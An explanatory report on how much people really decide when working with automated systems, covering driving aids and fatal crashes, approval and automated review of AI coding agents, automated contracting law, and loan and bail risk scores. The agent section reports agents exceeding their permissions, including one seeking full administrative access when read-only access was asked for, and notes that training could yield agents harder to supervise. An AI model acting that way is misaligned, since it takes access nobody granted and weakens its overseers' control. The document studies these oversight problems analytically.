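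Another approach, cooperative steering, lets the driver adjust the car's position in its lane without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers with this feature were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The finding is about what drivers say they would do, and it doesn't show that they crash less.

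### Do driving aids reduce crashes?

Carmakers can argue that a driving aid could save lives even if some drivers stopped paying attention, as long as it prevented enough of the mistakes drivers make. Computers don't get tired or drunk, and they can keep a steady distance for hours. Pipkorn and colleagues, some of whom worked at Volvo, cite an American government estimate that the critical reason for 94 per cent of crashes lay with the driver.

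But the 94 per cent figure leaves out the crashes that drivers avoided. Victor and colleagues note that in Sweden, passenger cars travel about 39 million kilometres for every crash that causes a severe or fatal injury. A car with an inattentive supervisor has to travel further than that between such crashes.

According to Tesla's published figures, its cars travel much farther between crashes with their driving aids on than the average American car does. The comparison favours Tesla because people use these aids heavily on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per kilometre, and because Teslas are newer than the average car. A fairer test would compare similar cars on similar roads.

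IIHS (2024) examined crash records and insurance claims and found little evidence that partial automation was preventing collisions. Its president compared the technology to "power windows or heated seats". Some of the data showed fewer crashes among cars with the aids, but the difference also appeared on slower roads where drivers were unlikely to have them switched on, so something else may explain it. The clearest evidence came from BMW and Nissan vehicles five to 11 years old. The researchers acknowledged that newer systems may be safer, according to the Cars.com article *IIHS study says partial automation may not prevent crashes*.

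Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. Earlier insurance research found that it roughly halved collisions with the vehicle in front. SAE International leaves it outside the six levels of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment while the driver keeps driving. It helps when a person who is already steering and watching the road makes a mistake, whereas a Level 2 driver has to watch the system and correct its mistakes.

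Removing the human supervisor may also work. IIHS (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68 per cent lower than those of human drivers. Waymo's cars are not driving aids, and they operate only in certain areas, so the result isn't evidence that partial automation (Level 2) is safe. It does suggest that the weakness of partial automation may come from sharing the driving between a person and the system, rather than from automation itself.

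### Two fatal crashes

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was watching a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software reclassified her repeatedly, but never as a pedestrian. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber's engineers had programmed it to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

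The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

The criminal outcome was much more one-sided. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Her case is an obvious example for those who argue that operators take the blame for failures of a whole system, although watching television while supervising a test car was also a serious failure of her own.

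In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil jury explicitly divided responsibility for an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee's Model S went through a junction at about 62 mph with Tesla's Autopilot on while he bent down to look for his phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

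In August 2025 the jury found the driver mostly responsible for the crash and Tesla 33 per cent responsible, but ordered Tesla to pay $242.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment and stresses that the driver bore more of the blame. The court could accept this and still uphold the finding that Tesla was partly responsible. The family maintains that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells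 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict and blamed McGee's recklessness, Curley reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

Both sides can agree that McGee looked away, but they dispute how far Tesla was responsible for his belief that he could. If a company's design or advertising leads a driver to expect too much from the car, the company has influenced his decision whether to supervise it, even though he remains free to look at the road.

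### The user-in-charge in UK law

The UK has tried to settle part of this question before a crash happens, through the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A car counts as travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it so as to intervene immediately.

While the self-driving feature is on, a person in the car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so is the "user-in-charge". Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as running a red light. Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", which every authorised car must have, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles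 Act 2024* adds that the authorisation must specify how the feature switches on and off and where people can use it. This should make it easier to establish who was driving at a given moment.

The immunity doesn't cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so a user-in-charge can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed. If the car was already speeding when she took the wheel, the Act can still protect her from liability for the result of that speeding, provided her own driving since then has met the standard of a careful and competent driver. A court may have to decide whether she did enough in a few seconds.

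The Act became law in May 2024, but these provisions take effect only when ministers bring them into force. They wouldn't have protected Vasquez or McGee. Uber employed Vasquez to monitor its car, and McGee had to monitor his while using Autopilot, so neither car was travelling autonomously in the Act's sense. A person supervising a Level 2 car in the UK remains its driver in law, even if she never touches the wheel during the trip.

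## Which choices stay with a person when an AI agent acts?

A person who uses an AI agent makes her main choices before it acts. She decides what goal to set, what the agent may access or change, how much time or money it may spend, and when it has to stop and ask her. A loan officer signs off on each outcome, but an agent given one instruction may take hundreds of actions, most of which the person never sees.

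Agents are still rare outside software development, according to a study by the AI company Anthropic reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, so most of the evidence comes from that field. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31 per cent of developers used agents in 2025 and 59 per cent in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

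### Changing a company's code

Suppose a developer at an online shop tells an agent to fix a bug that lets customers use the same discount code twice. She allows it to edit files in the shop's project folder, requires it to ask before going online, and gives it an hour. The agent finds the cause and rewrites part of the checkout program. Along the way it asks to download a testing tool, and she agrees. She reads the finished code before it goes live.

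| Choice | What happened | Who made it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop customers using a code twice | Developer, beforehand |
| Permissions | Edit the project folder, but ask before going online | Developer, beforehand |
| Budget | One hour | Developer, beforehand |
| Where to look | Read 60 files | Agent |
| Diagnosis | Trace the fault to the checkout program | Agent |
| Method | Rewrite the faulty part instead of adding a check | Agent |
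| Outside software | Download a testing tool | Developer, at a prompt |
| Orders with two different codes | Apply only the larger discount | Agent |
| When to stop | Once all the tests pass | Agent |
| Release | Put the new code on the live website | Developer, at a prompt |

The developer's instruction covered one discount code used twice. When the agent rewrote the program, it also had to handle orders with two different codes, and it kept the larger discount. A manager would normally set that rule, since it affects what customers pay. If the developer doesn't notice the rule when she reads the code, nobody at the shop will have chosen it.

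Companies differ in where their agents stop to ask for approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can read and search files freely, but by default it asked before modifying them or running a command, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's agent, Codex, can edit files and run commands inside a set boundary, called a sandbox, and asks before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, so a user who approved every request by hand would have reviewed only the other 720. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a single task can move between level 5, where the computer waits for approval, and level 7, where it acts and then informs the person.

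Answering an approval prompt can also permit later actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. If the developer chooses session-wide approval when the agent asks to download the testing tool, she may also be approving downloads she hasn't thought of.

Permissions capture only part of what a person wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and concluded that tools should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. In a 2026 case inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked it. If the only safeguard had been an approval prompt, a person who accepted it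 without reading would have authorised access that nobody wanted.

### Approving each action, the plan or the finished work

Approving each action gives a person the most chances to say no, but the prompts often don't tell her what she is agreeing to. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial tools show the raw command on a single line. A command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). These were all reports of failures, so they can't show how often prompts prevented one.

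Approving a plan lets the person judge the approach while it is still easy to change. If the agent's plan had mentioned orders with two codes, the developer could have asked a manager what the rule should be. But the plan may turn out not to work halfway through the task, or the agent may do something the plan left out. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), experienced developers tended to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. One compromise is to add checkpoints during the task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, though their preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

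Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes interrupts people least. At the robotics company Nuro, agents work overnight and engineers review the results in the morning. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that Amazon has required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Later review works well for code because developers keep old versions and can undo a bad edit, but it works badly for actions that leave no trace in the code. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and that reading a file can expose secrets, and a review of the finished work may come too late to prevent either.

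People can also write detailed rules in advance about what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of work in which the agent sometimes went beyond their request. Their own rules blocked less of this overreach than either alternative. When the agent asked, people explicitly approved most of the excessive actions, so a rule that makes the agent ask first protects them only if they refuse.

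The developer at the online shop would do best to combine these methods. She can approve the plan, review the code afterwards, and keep individual prompts for the few actions she can't undo.

### How often users approve, and why

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how people supervise an agent. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts; Anthropic had earlier reported 93 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and it published the newer ones to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

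One interpretation is that people are tired of prompts and have stopped reading them. Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This suggests fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so part of the drop may be because more of the testers who saw the command late were fast clickers. The testers were also working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than they would at work.

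Wu and colleagues, who don't work for a company that makes agents, found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to be the main reason.

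The other interpretation is that users have good reason to trust the agent and step in when it matters. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic says. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives, so a careful person might also approve nearly all of them. Claude Code's users also reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections may just be requests for changes, but people at least seem to read the plans.

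Experienced users give an AI agent more autonomy but also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's study, as The Decoder reported, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5 per cent of the agent's work steps to about 9 per cent. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Interruptions also reflect only the problems users noticed, so the rate doesn't measure how many they missed.

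On balance, the figures suggest that people give real attention to plans and visible problems, and much less to individual commands. If so, approving a plan is better evidence of a human choice than approving a command.

### The argument that agents weaken their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame this inattention on the way companies design and deploy agents. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release can't find every failure, and someone has to supervise the agent while it works. Usually that person is the user, who is also trying to finish her own work. To supervise properly, she would have to judge each request as an expert would and keep track of the agent's plan, tools and reasoning, even though the agent produces text faster than she can read it.

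Mitchell and colleagues expect that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at overseeing AI agents as they use them more. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less its operator practises the skills she will need when it fails. By the same logic, a developer who stops writing code will become worse at judging an agent's code.

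Companies often use people's reactions to train their systems. If a company counts approvals as a sign of success, it may train its agent to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that a tired person will accept. Those careless approvals would then help create an agent that is harder to supervise.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. There is good evidence that people tire of prompts. The claim that supervising agents erodes skill rests mostly on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts and studies of chatbots, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures how well developers judge code before and after a year of supervising agents. The training problem is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem.

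They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and relies on the user to authorise each important step. Following a long plan while the agent carries it out is harder than judging a web page. This is a fair reply, but it applies mainly to people who try to follow every step, and many experienced users no longer do.

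Mitchell and colleagues don't want companies to stop using agents. Among other things, they propose that users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, review related changes together, and regularly do some of the work without help.

### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation start from the same fact, that people approve nearly everything. If so, asking them more often gives little protection and can backfire. Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, report that frustrated users switch off all restrictions or write very broad rules. A sizeable minority inside the company had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program.

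OpenAI's alternative is to have a second agent review the requests. In the sample of 10,000 actions, the second agent approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused seven. The first agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, and the other three reached the user. If she took ten seconds to answer each request, all 720 would take two hours. She could spend ten minutes on each of the three that reached her and still save an hour and a half.

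Anthropic's auto mode works in a similar way. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent). The testers rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total only to 943. At least for obviously dangerous commands, the automated check was far better than a person clicking through prompts.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, so the manual sessions may have included more of the dangerous work. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in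 which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who already checks every action carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues could accept much of this, since their own remedies include automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval. The harder question is how well a person will judge the three requests that still reach her. She will be less tired than someone who has answered 720, but she won't have followed the work behind these three, and she may be out of practice. The experiment doesn't answer this question because it tested people on a stream of routine prompts, not a few rare ones.

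Delegation also gives more of the choice to the company that makes the agent. Auto mode comes with more than 20 standard rules about what to block. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Users can change the rules or switch auto mode off, but someone who never opens the settings lets Anthropic decide when the agent asks her. Her position is a little like that of the Polish counsellors, who worked with a formula that ministry officials had tuned.

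Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or effects that people can undo. All three would leave the developer with some control even if she approved nothing while the agent worked.

### Who is bound by an agent's contract?

When an agent buys or sells something, the other side needs to know who must honour the deal. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) addresses this in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted in 2024. The Model Law is a template for national legislation and has no force in a country that hasn't enacted it.

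Article 5 provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 sets out how a system's action is attributed to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, their agreement applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if she didn't know about the individual steps. She can't disown the action merely because the outcome was unexpected.

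The user in this sense can be someone other than the company that operates the system. A traveller who books a flight through an agent on someone else's platform would probably be the user, because she wanted the ticket and benefits from it. A court would also consider who deployed the system and who controlled its settings. Businesses can avoid the uncertainty by agreeing on terms in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not adopted the May 2026 draft.

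UNCITRAL's drafters treat an automated system as a tool and look for the person with the strongest link to what the system did, which doesn't require establishing who made the decision. They avoided the word "decision" in Article 5 because it might imply that the system has a will of its own.

Suppose a company tells its agent to order 100 laptops and the agent orders 1,000. Under Article 7 the order is the company's, although nobody there wanted it. That doesn't necessarily mean the company has to pay, because attribution is separate from liability. The ordinary law on mistakes may still help it. Countries can also enact the optional Article 8, which would prevent the seller from relying on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. This rule might well apply to a seller that had supplied the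 company with 100 laptops every year, while one that had never dealt with the company could more easily say it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Under Article 10 of the Model Law, the company can't use the agent as an excuse for breaking the law or the contract, unless another law provides otherwise. If the agent was faulty, the company may have a claim against the supplier, but that depends on laws other than the Model Law.

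## Does a high acceptance rate mean the system decides?

A high acceptance rate does not by itself mean the system decides. Two loan officers who each accept 980 of 1,000 recommendations can differ greatly in how many of the system's errors they correct and how much it influences them.

### Thirty errors or 68

Suppose 50 of the bank's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The officer has only two options, so she corrects an error when she overrides a wrong recommendation and creates one when she overrides a right one. If *k* of her 20 overrides fall on wrong recommendations, the number of errors left at the end is

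50 − *k* + (20 − *k*) = 70 − 2*k*.

| Overrides that fall on wrong recommendations | Errors left |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 1 (the average if she picks files at random) | 68 |
| 0 | 70 |

An officer who overrides 20 recommendations, all of them wrong, reduces the errors from 50 to 30. If she picks the 20 files at random, she will correct one error on average, because 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, and introduce 19 new ones. The bank then has 68 errors, 18 more than if she had accepted every recommendation without reading the files. To improve on the system, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides.

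The acceptance rate does limit how well she can have done. A perfect reviewer would have overridden all 50 wrong recommendations and accepted 95 per cent, so a reviewer who accepted 98 per cent must have accepted at least 30 wrong ones. But if the system had made only 20 errors, a perfect reviewer would have accepted 98 per cent. The bank can't tell whether 98 per cent is too high until it knows how often the system is wrong.

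A bank can count the approved loans that went bad, but it can't learn how many of the applicants its loan officers refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

### Agreement and influence

Suppose the bank could find out what the officer would have decided on the same files without the computer. If her decisions would have matched the recommendations in 970 cases, then seeing them must have changed her decision in at least 10 of the 980 cases where she accepted them. If only 700 would have matched, it must have changed her decision in at least 280.

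These are minimums because seeing a recommendation can also lead an officer to reject an answer she would have reached on her own, perhaps because she distrusts the computer on certain kinds of loan. Without the recommendations, the first officer would have disagreed with the computer in 30 cases. Seeing them might have led her to accept the computer's answer in all 30 and reject it in 20 others. The number of changed outcomes is therefore between 10 and 50 for the first officer and between 280 and 320 for the second, although both have an acceptance rate of 98 per cent.

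A more exact way to define the influence of a recommendation is to ask what happens when someone switches it and leaves the file alone:

influence = P(refusal, if the system recommends refusal) − P(refusal, if the system recommends approval).

Both probabilities have to be for the same files. The result is 0 for an officer who ignores the recommendation and 1 for an officer who always follows it.

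The bank can't calculate this from its ordinary records. If the officer's overrides are evenly split, she refused 490 (98 per cent) of the 500 applicants the computer recommended refusing and 10 (2 per cent) of the 500 it recommended approving. The difference of 96 percentage points can't all be attributed to the computer, because the two groups contain different people. The first group probably had lower incomes and more debt, and a careful officer would have refused most of them without any advice.

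Switching recommendations on purpose would mean giving some applicants advice that the bank believed to be wrong. Sometimes an accidental error can provide the same evidence. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes research on American sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of punishments to judges. In some cases officials had miscalculated the recommendation, making it too high or too low for the facts. These mistakes affected the sentences, which suggests that judges were responding to the recommendation and not only to the facts behind it.

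A bank could more easily hide the recommendation from the officer in half of the files, chosen at random, and compare how often she agreed with the recommendation when she could see it and when she could not. With 500 files in each half, the standard error of the difference would be about one percentage point. That is precise enough to identify the officer who would have agreed in only 700 cases, but not to show whether the other officer's agreement rose from 97 to 98 per cent.

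### A measure of the person's share

Engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to express a person's contribution as a single number. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome has probability *p* and its alternative has probability 1 − *p*, the entropy in bits is

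H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Douer and Meyer define the person's responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the system's part is known:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

For a system that classifies cases and advises a person, Z is the final outcome and Y is the system's classification. The measure is 0 if the classification completely determines the outcome and 1 if the two are unrelated. The general formula also accounts for the data the system collected and how it analysed them.

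In the loan case, suppose the officer turns 10 recommended approvals into refusals and 10 recommended refusals into approvals. She still approves 500 loans and refuses 500, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once someone knows the recommendation, the only remaining uncertainty is the 2 per cent chance that she overrode it:

H(Z | Y) = 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.029 ≈ 0.14.

Her responsibility is therefore about 0.14. If all 20 overrides had turned approvals into refusals, it would be slightly lower, at 0.12.

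The figure stays at 0.14 whether her overrides leave the bank with 30 errors or 68, because the formula doesn't depend on which outcomes were right. An officer who ignored the files and tossed a coin for every applicant would have a responsibility of 1, the highest possible, because nobody could predict her decisions from the recommendations. An officer who did the opposite of every recommendation would have a responsibility of 0, because the recommendations would fully determine her decisions.

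The measure also doesn't distinguish independent agreement from obedience. The officer who would have agreed in 970 cases and the one who would have agreed in 700 both score 0.14. If an officer and a computer worked in separate rooms and both judged every file perfectly, her responsibility would be 0 even though she never saw its advice. Douer and Meyer describe their measure as the person's *unique* contribution, and in that narrow sense the result is correct, because the computer alone would have produced the same outcomes. But it is a poor reason to conclude that she made no decisions.

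They wanted to help designers predict, before building a system, how much a person would add to it. They applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who has independent information and can overrule it. They assumed that the operator was rational and knew how reliable the weapon was. The operator's responsibility fell below 20 per cent when the weapon was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and was close to zero when the weapon was more than three times as good.

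Operators kept more responsibility if they disagreed with the designers about which mistakes were worse. In one example, where the weapon was three times as good as its operator, the operator's responsibility rose from less than 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when their thresholds for attack were very different. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who minds turning away a reliable borrower more than her managers do would have more responsibility for the outcomes than one who shares their priorities.

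Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the person may have the final word and still contribute almost nothing. Their model gives the same result whether a weapon needs the operator's approval or proceeds unless she stops it. But the model ignores time, and a supervising driver with three seconds to act is clearly in a worse position than an officer who can leave a file until tomorrow. It also assumes that people behave consistently, when in practice they learn and get tired. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at intervals if behaviour is changing. In a later paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), they distinguish the responsibility their model predicts from the responsibility calculated from people's observed behaviour, and both from how responsible people feel.

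### Two trials with bail judges

Some of the best evidence on how recommendations influence decisions comes from American courts. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must deposit money, known as cash bail, to go free before trial. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history to rate the risk that he will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. Researchers usually call a decision not to require cash bail "release", though the defendant may stay in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

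In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year of this trial. Judges released 705 of 943 defendants when they didn't have the PSA and 705 of 948 when they did. Judging by these totals, the PSA seems to have made almost no difference.

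Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judges hadn't seen. Decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when judges did not have it and 75.5 per cent when they did. The increase of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. The 75.5 per cent acceptance rate alone greatly overstates the PSA's influence, because most of those matches would have happened without it.

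In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report on 9,855 cases from a newer and larger trial in four Utah counties. The judges held no hearing and worked from files, much as a loan officer does. They had the charges, a short sworn statement (usually from the arresting officer), any criminal record they chose to look up and, for a randomly chosen half of defendants, the PSA.

The figures below, calculated from the counts and percentages in both trials, show how judges' decisions compared with the recommendations.

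| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| **Dane County:** decisions that matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Released, when the PSA recommended release | 85% | 89% |
| Given cash bail, when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| **Utah:** decisions that matched the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| Released, when the PSA recommended release | 20% | 28% |
| Given cash bail, when the PSA did not recommend release | 85% | 84% |

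In Dane County, the PSA made judges more lenient with some defendants and stricter with others. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the number of releases hardly changed. An organisation that compared only its overall approval rates before and after introducing a system could miss this kind of influence.

Utah's judges rejected most of the PSA's recommendations to release people. Yet among defendants the PSA recommended releasing, judges released 28 per cent when they saw the recommendation and 20 per cent when they did not. With more than 3,000 cases in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation. So a system can have a low acceptance rate and still change many outcomes. Measured by the net change, the PSA accounted for about 12 of every 100 decisions that matched its recommendations in Utah, compared with about 7 in Dane County, where judges followed it far more often.

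The problem with the responsibility measure also appears in the Dane County figures. Judges who didn't see the PSA made every decision without it, but the formula gives them a responsibility of 0.91 rather than 1, because their decisions and the PSA both depended on defendants' criminal records. Judges who saw the PSA have a responsibility of 0.83. The difference of 0.08 is a better guide to the PSA's effect than either number alone.

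In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most, and they find no evidence that judges rely on them too much. The first conclusion fits both trials well. The second is harder to establish from averages, since the average effect could be small even if a few judges follow every recommendation. A high override rate doesn't establish it either, because whether judges rely on a score too much depends on what they do when the score is wrong.

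### Kentucky's new recommendations

Kentucky has used pretrial risk assessments since 1976. In June 2011, a new policy required judges to consider them and recommended that people with low or moderate scores not have to pay money bail. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the assessments became mandatory.

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson was the first to study this policy, in 2018. According to a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, the same reform and a similar one in Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were in jail or prison. Judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. The two findings on Kentucky can both be true. A recommendation can influence what a judge orders without having much effect on whether the defendant is detained, because some of the people who no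 longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

Albright used the policy to study the recommendation separately from the score. Judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, and the method of calculating it didn't change in June 2011. According to the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works, scores of 6 to 13 counted as moderate and scores of 14 to 24 as high. Defendants with 13 and 14 points therefore had almost the same measured risk, but after the change only those with 13 came with a recommendation of leniency.

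Albright compared how decisions changed for defendants just on either side of this line. She also compared all low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, before and after the change. Lenient decisions became about 50 per cent more common for the low- and moderate-risk group as a whole, and about 40 per cent more common for those in it who were near the line.

Some of this could have come from the score itself, since judges who had ignored it before June 2011 now had to consider it. To estimate how often judges had ignored it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk. The recommendation was the same on both sides of that line, so any jump in judges' decisions there must have come from the risk label. She compared the jump before and after the change and estimated that judges had already used the labels in about 80 per cent of cases. After she adjusted for the remaining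 cases, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common for defendants near the upper line.

She also examined people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A "low risk" label gives a judge no new information about such a person, but the rate of lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. If a judge releases someone on his own initiative and the person commits a serious crime, the judge looks responsible. If the official system recommended release, some of the blame goes to the people who designed it. Her results are consistent with this, but also with judges taking the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted.

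On either explanation, the judge learned little new about the defendant. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, a superior defers because she lacks information. A Kentucky judge could have studied the file thoroughly, formed his own view, and still followed the recommendation because it was safer for him. In that case, much of the influence belongs to the officials who decided that moderate risk should mean no money bail, since they could have attached a different recommendation to the same score.

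Albright mentions a possible parallel at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where the release rate for detainees fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk assessment. But the agency changed the risk predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not have been the whole cause.

### Are the overrides any good?

A person who often overrides a system has more effect on the outcomes, but she may make them worse. This is hard to test with bail judges because of selective labels. If a judge imposes bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released without it.

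Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way round this for the Dane County trial. They counted release as the right decision for anyone who would appear in court and stay out of trouble if released, and cash bail as the right decision for everyone else. Because court staff had in effect assigned the PSA at random, the two groups of defendants should contain about the same share of people who were safe to release. If judges with the PSA released more of those people, they must have imposed unnecessary bail on correspondingly fewer. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

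In Dane County, the PSA did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Judges who saw its recommendations overrode about a quarter of them, and accepting them all would have led to worse decisions than the judges made with or without the PSA. The difference was statistically significant for missed court dates and new violent crime, and the PSA was especially likely to recommend bail for people who didn't need it.

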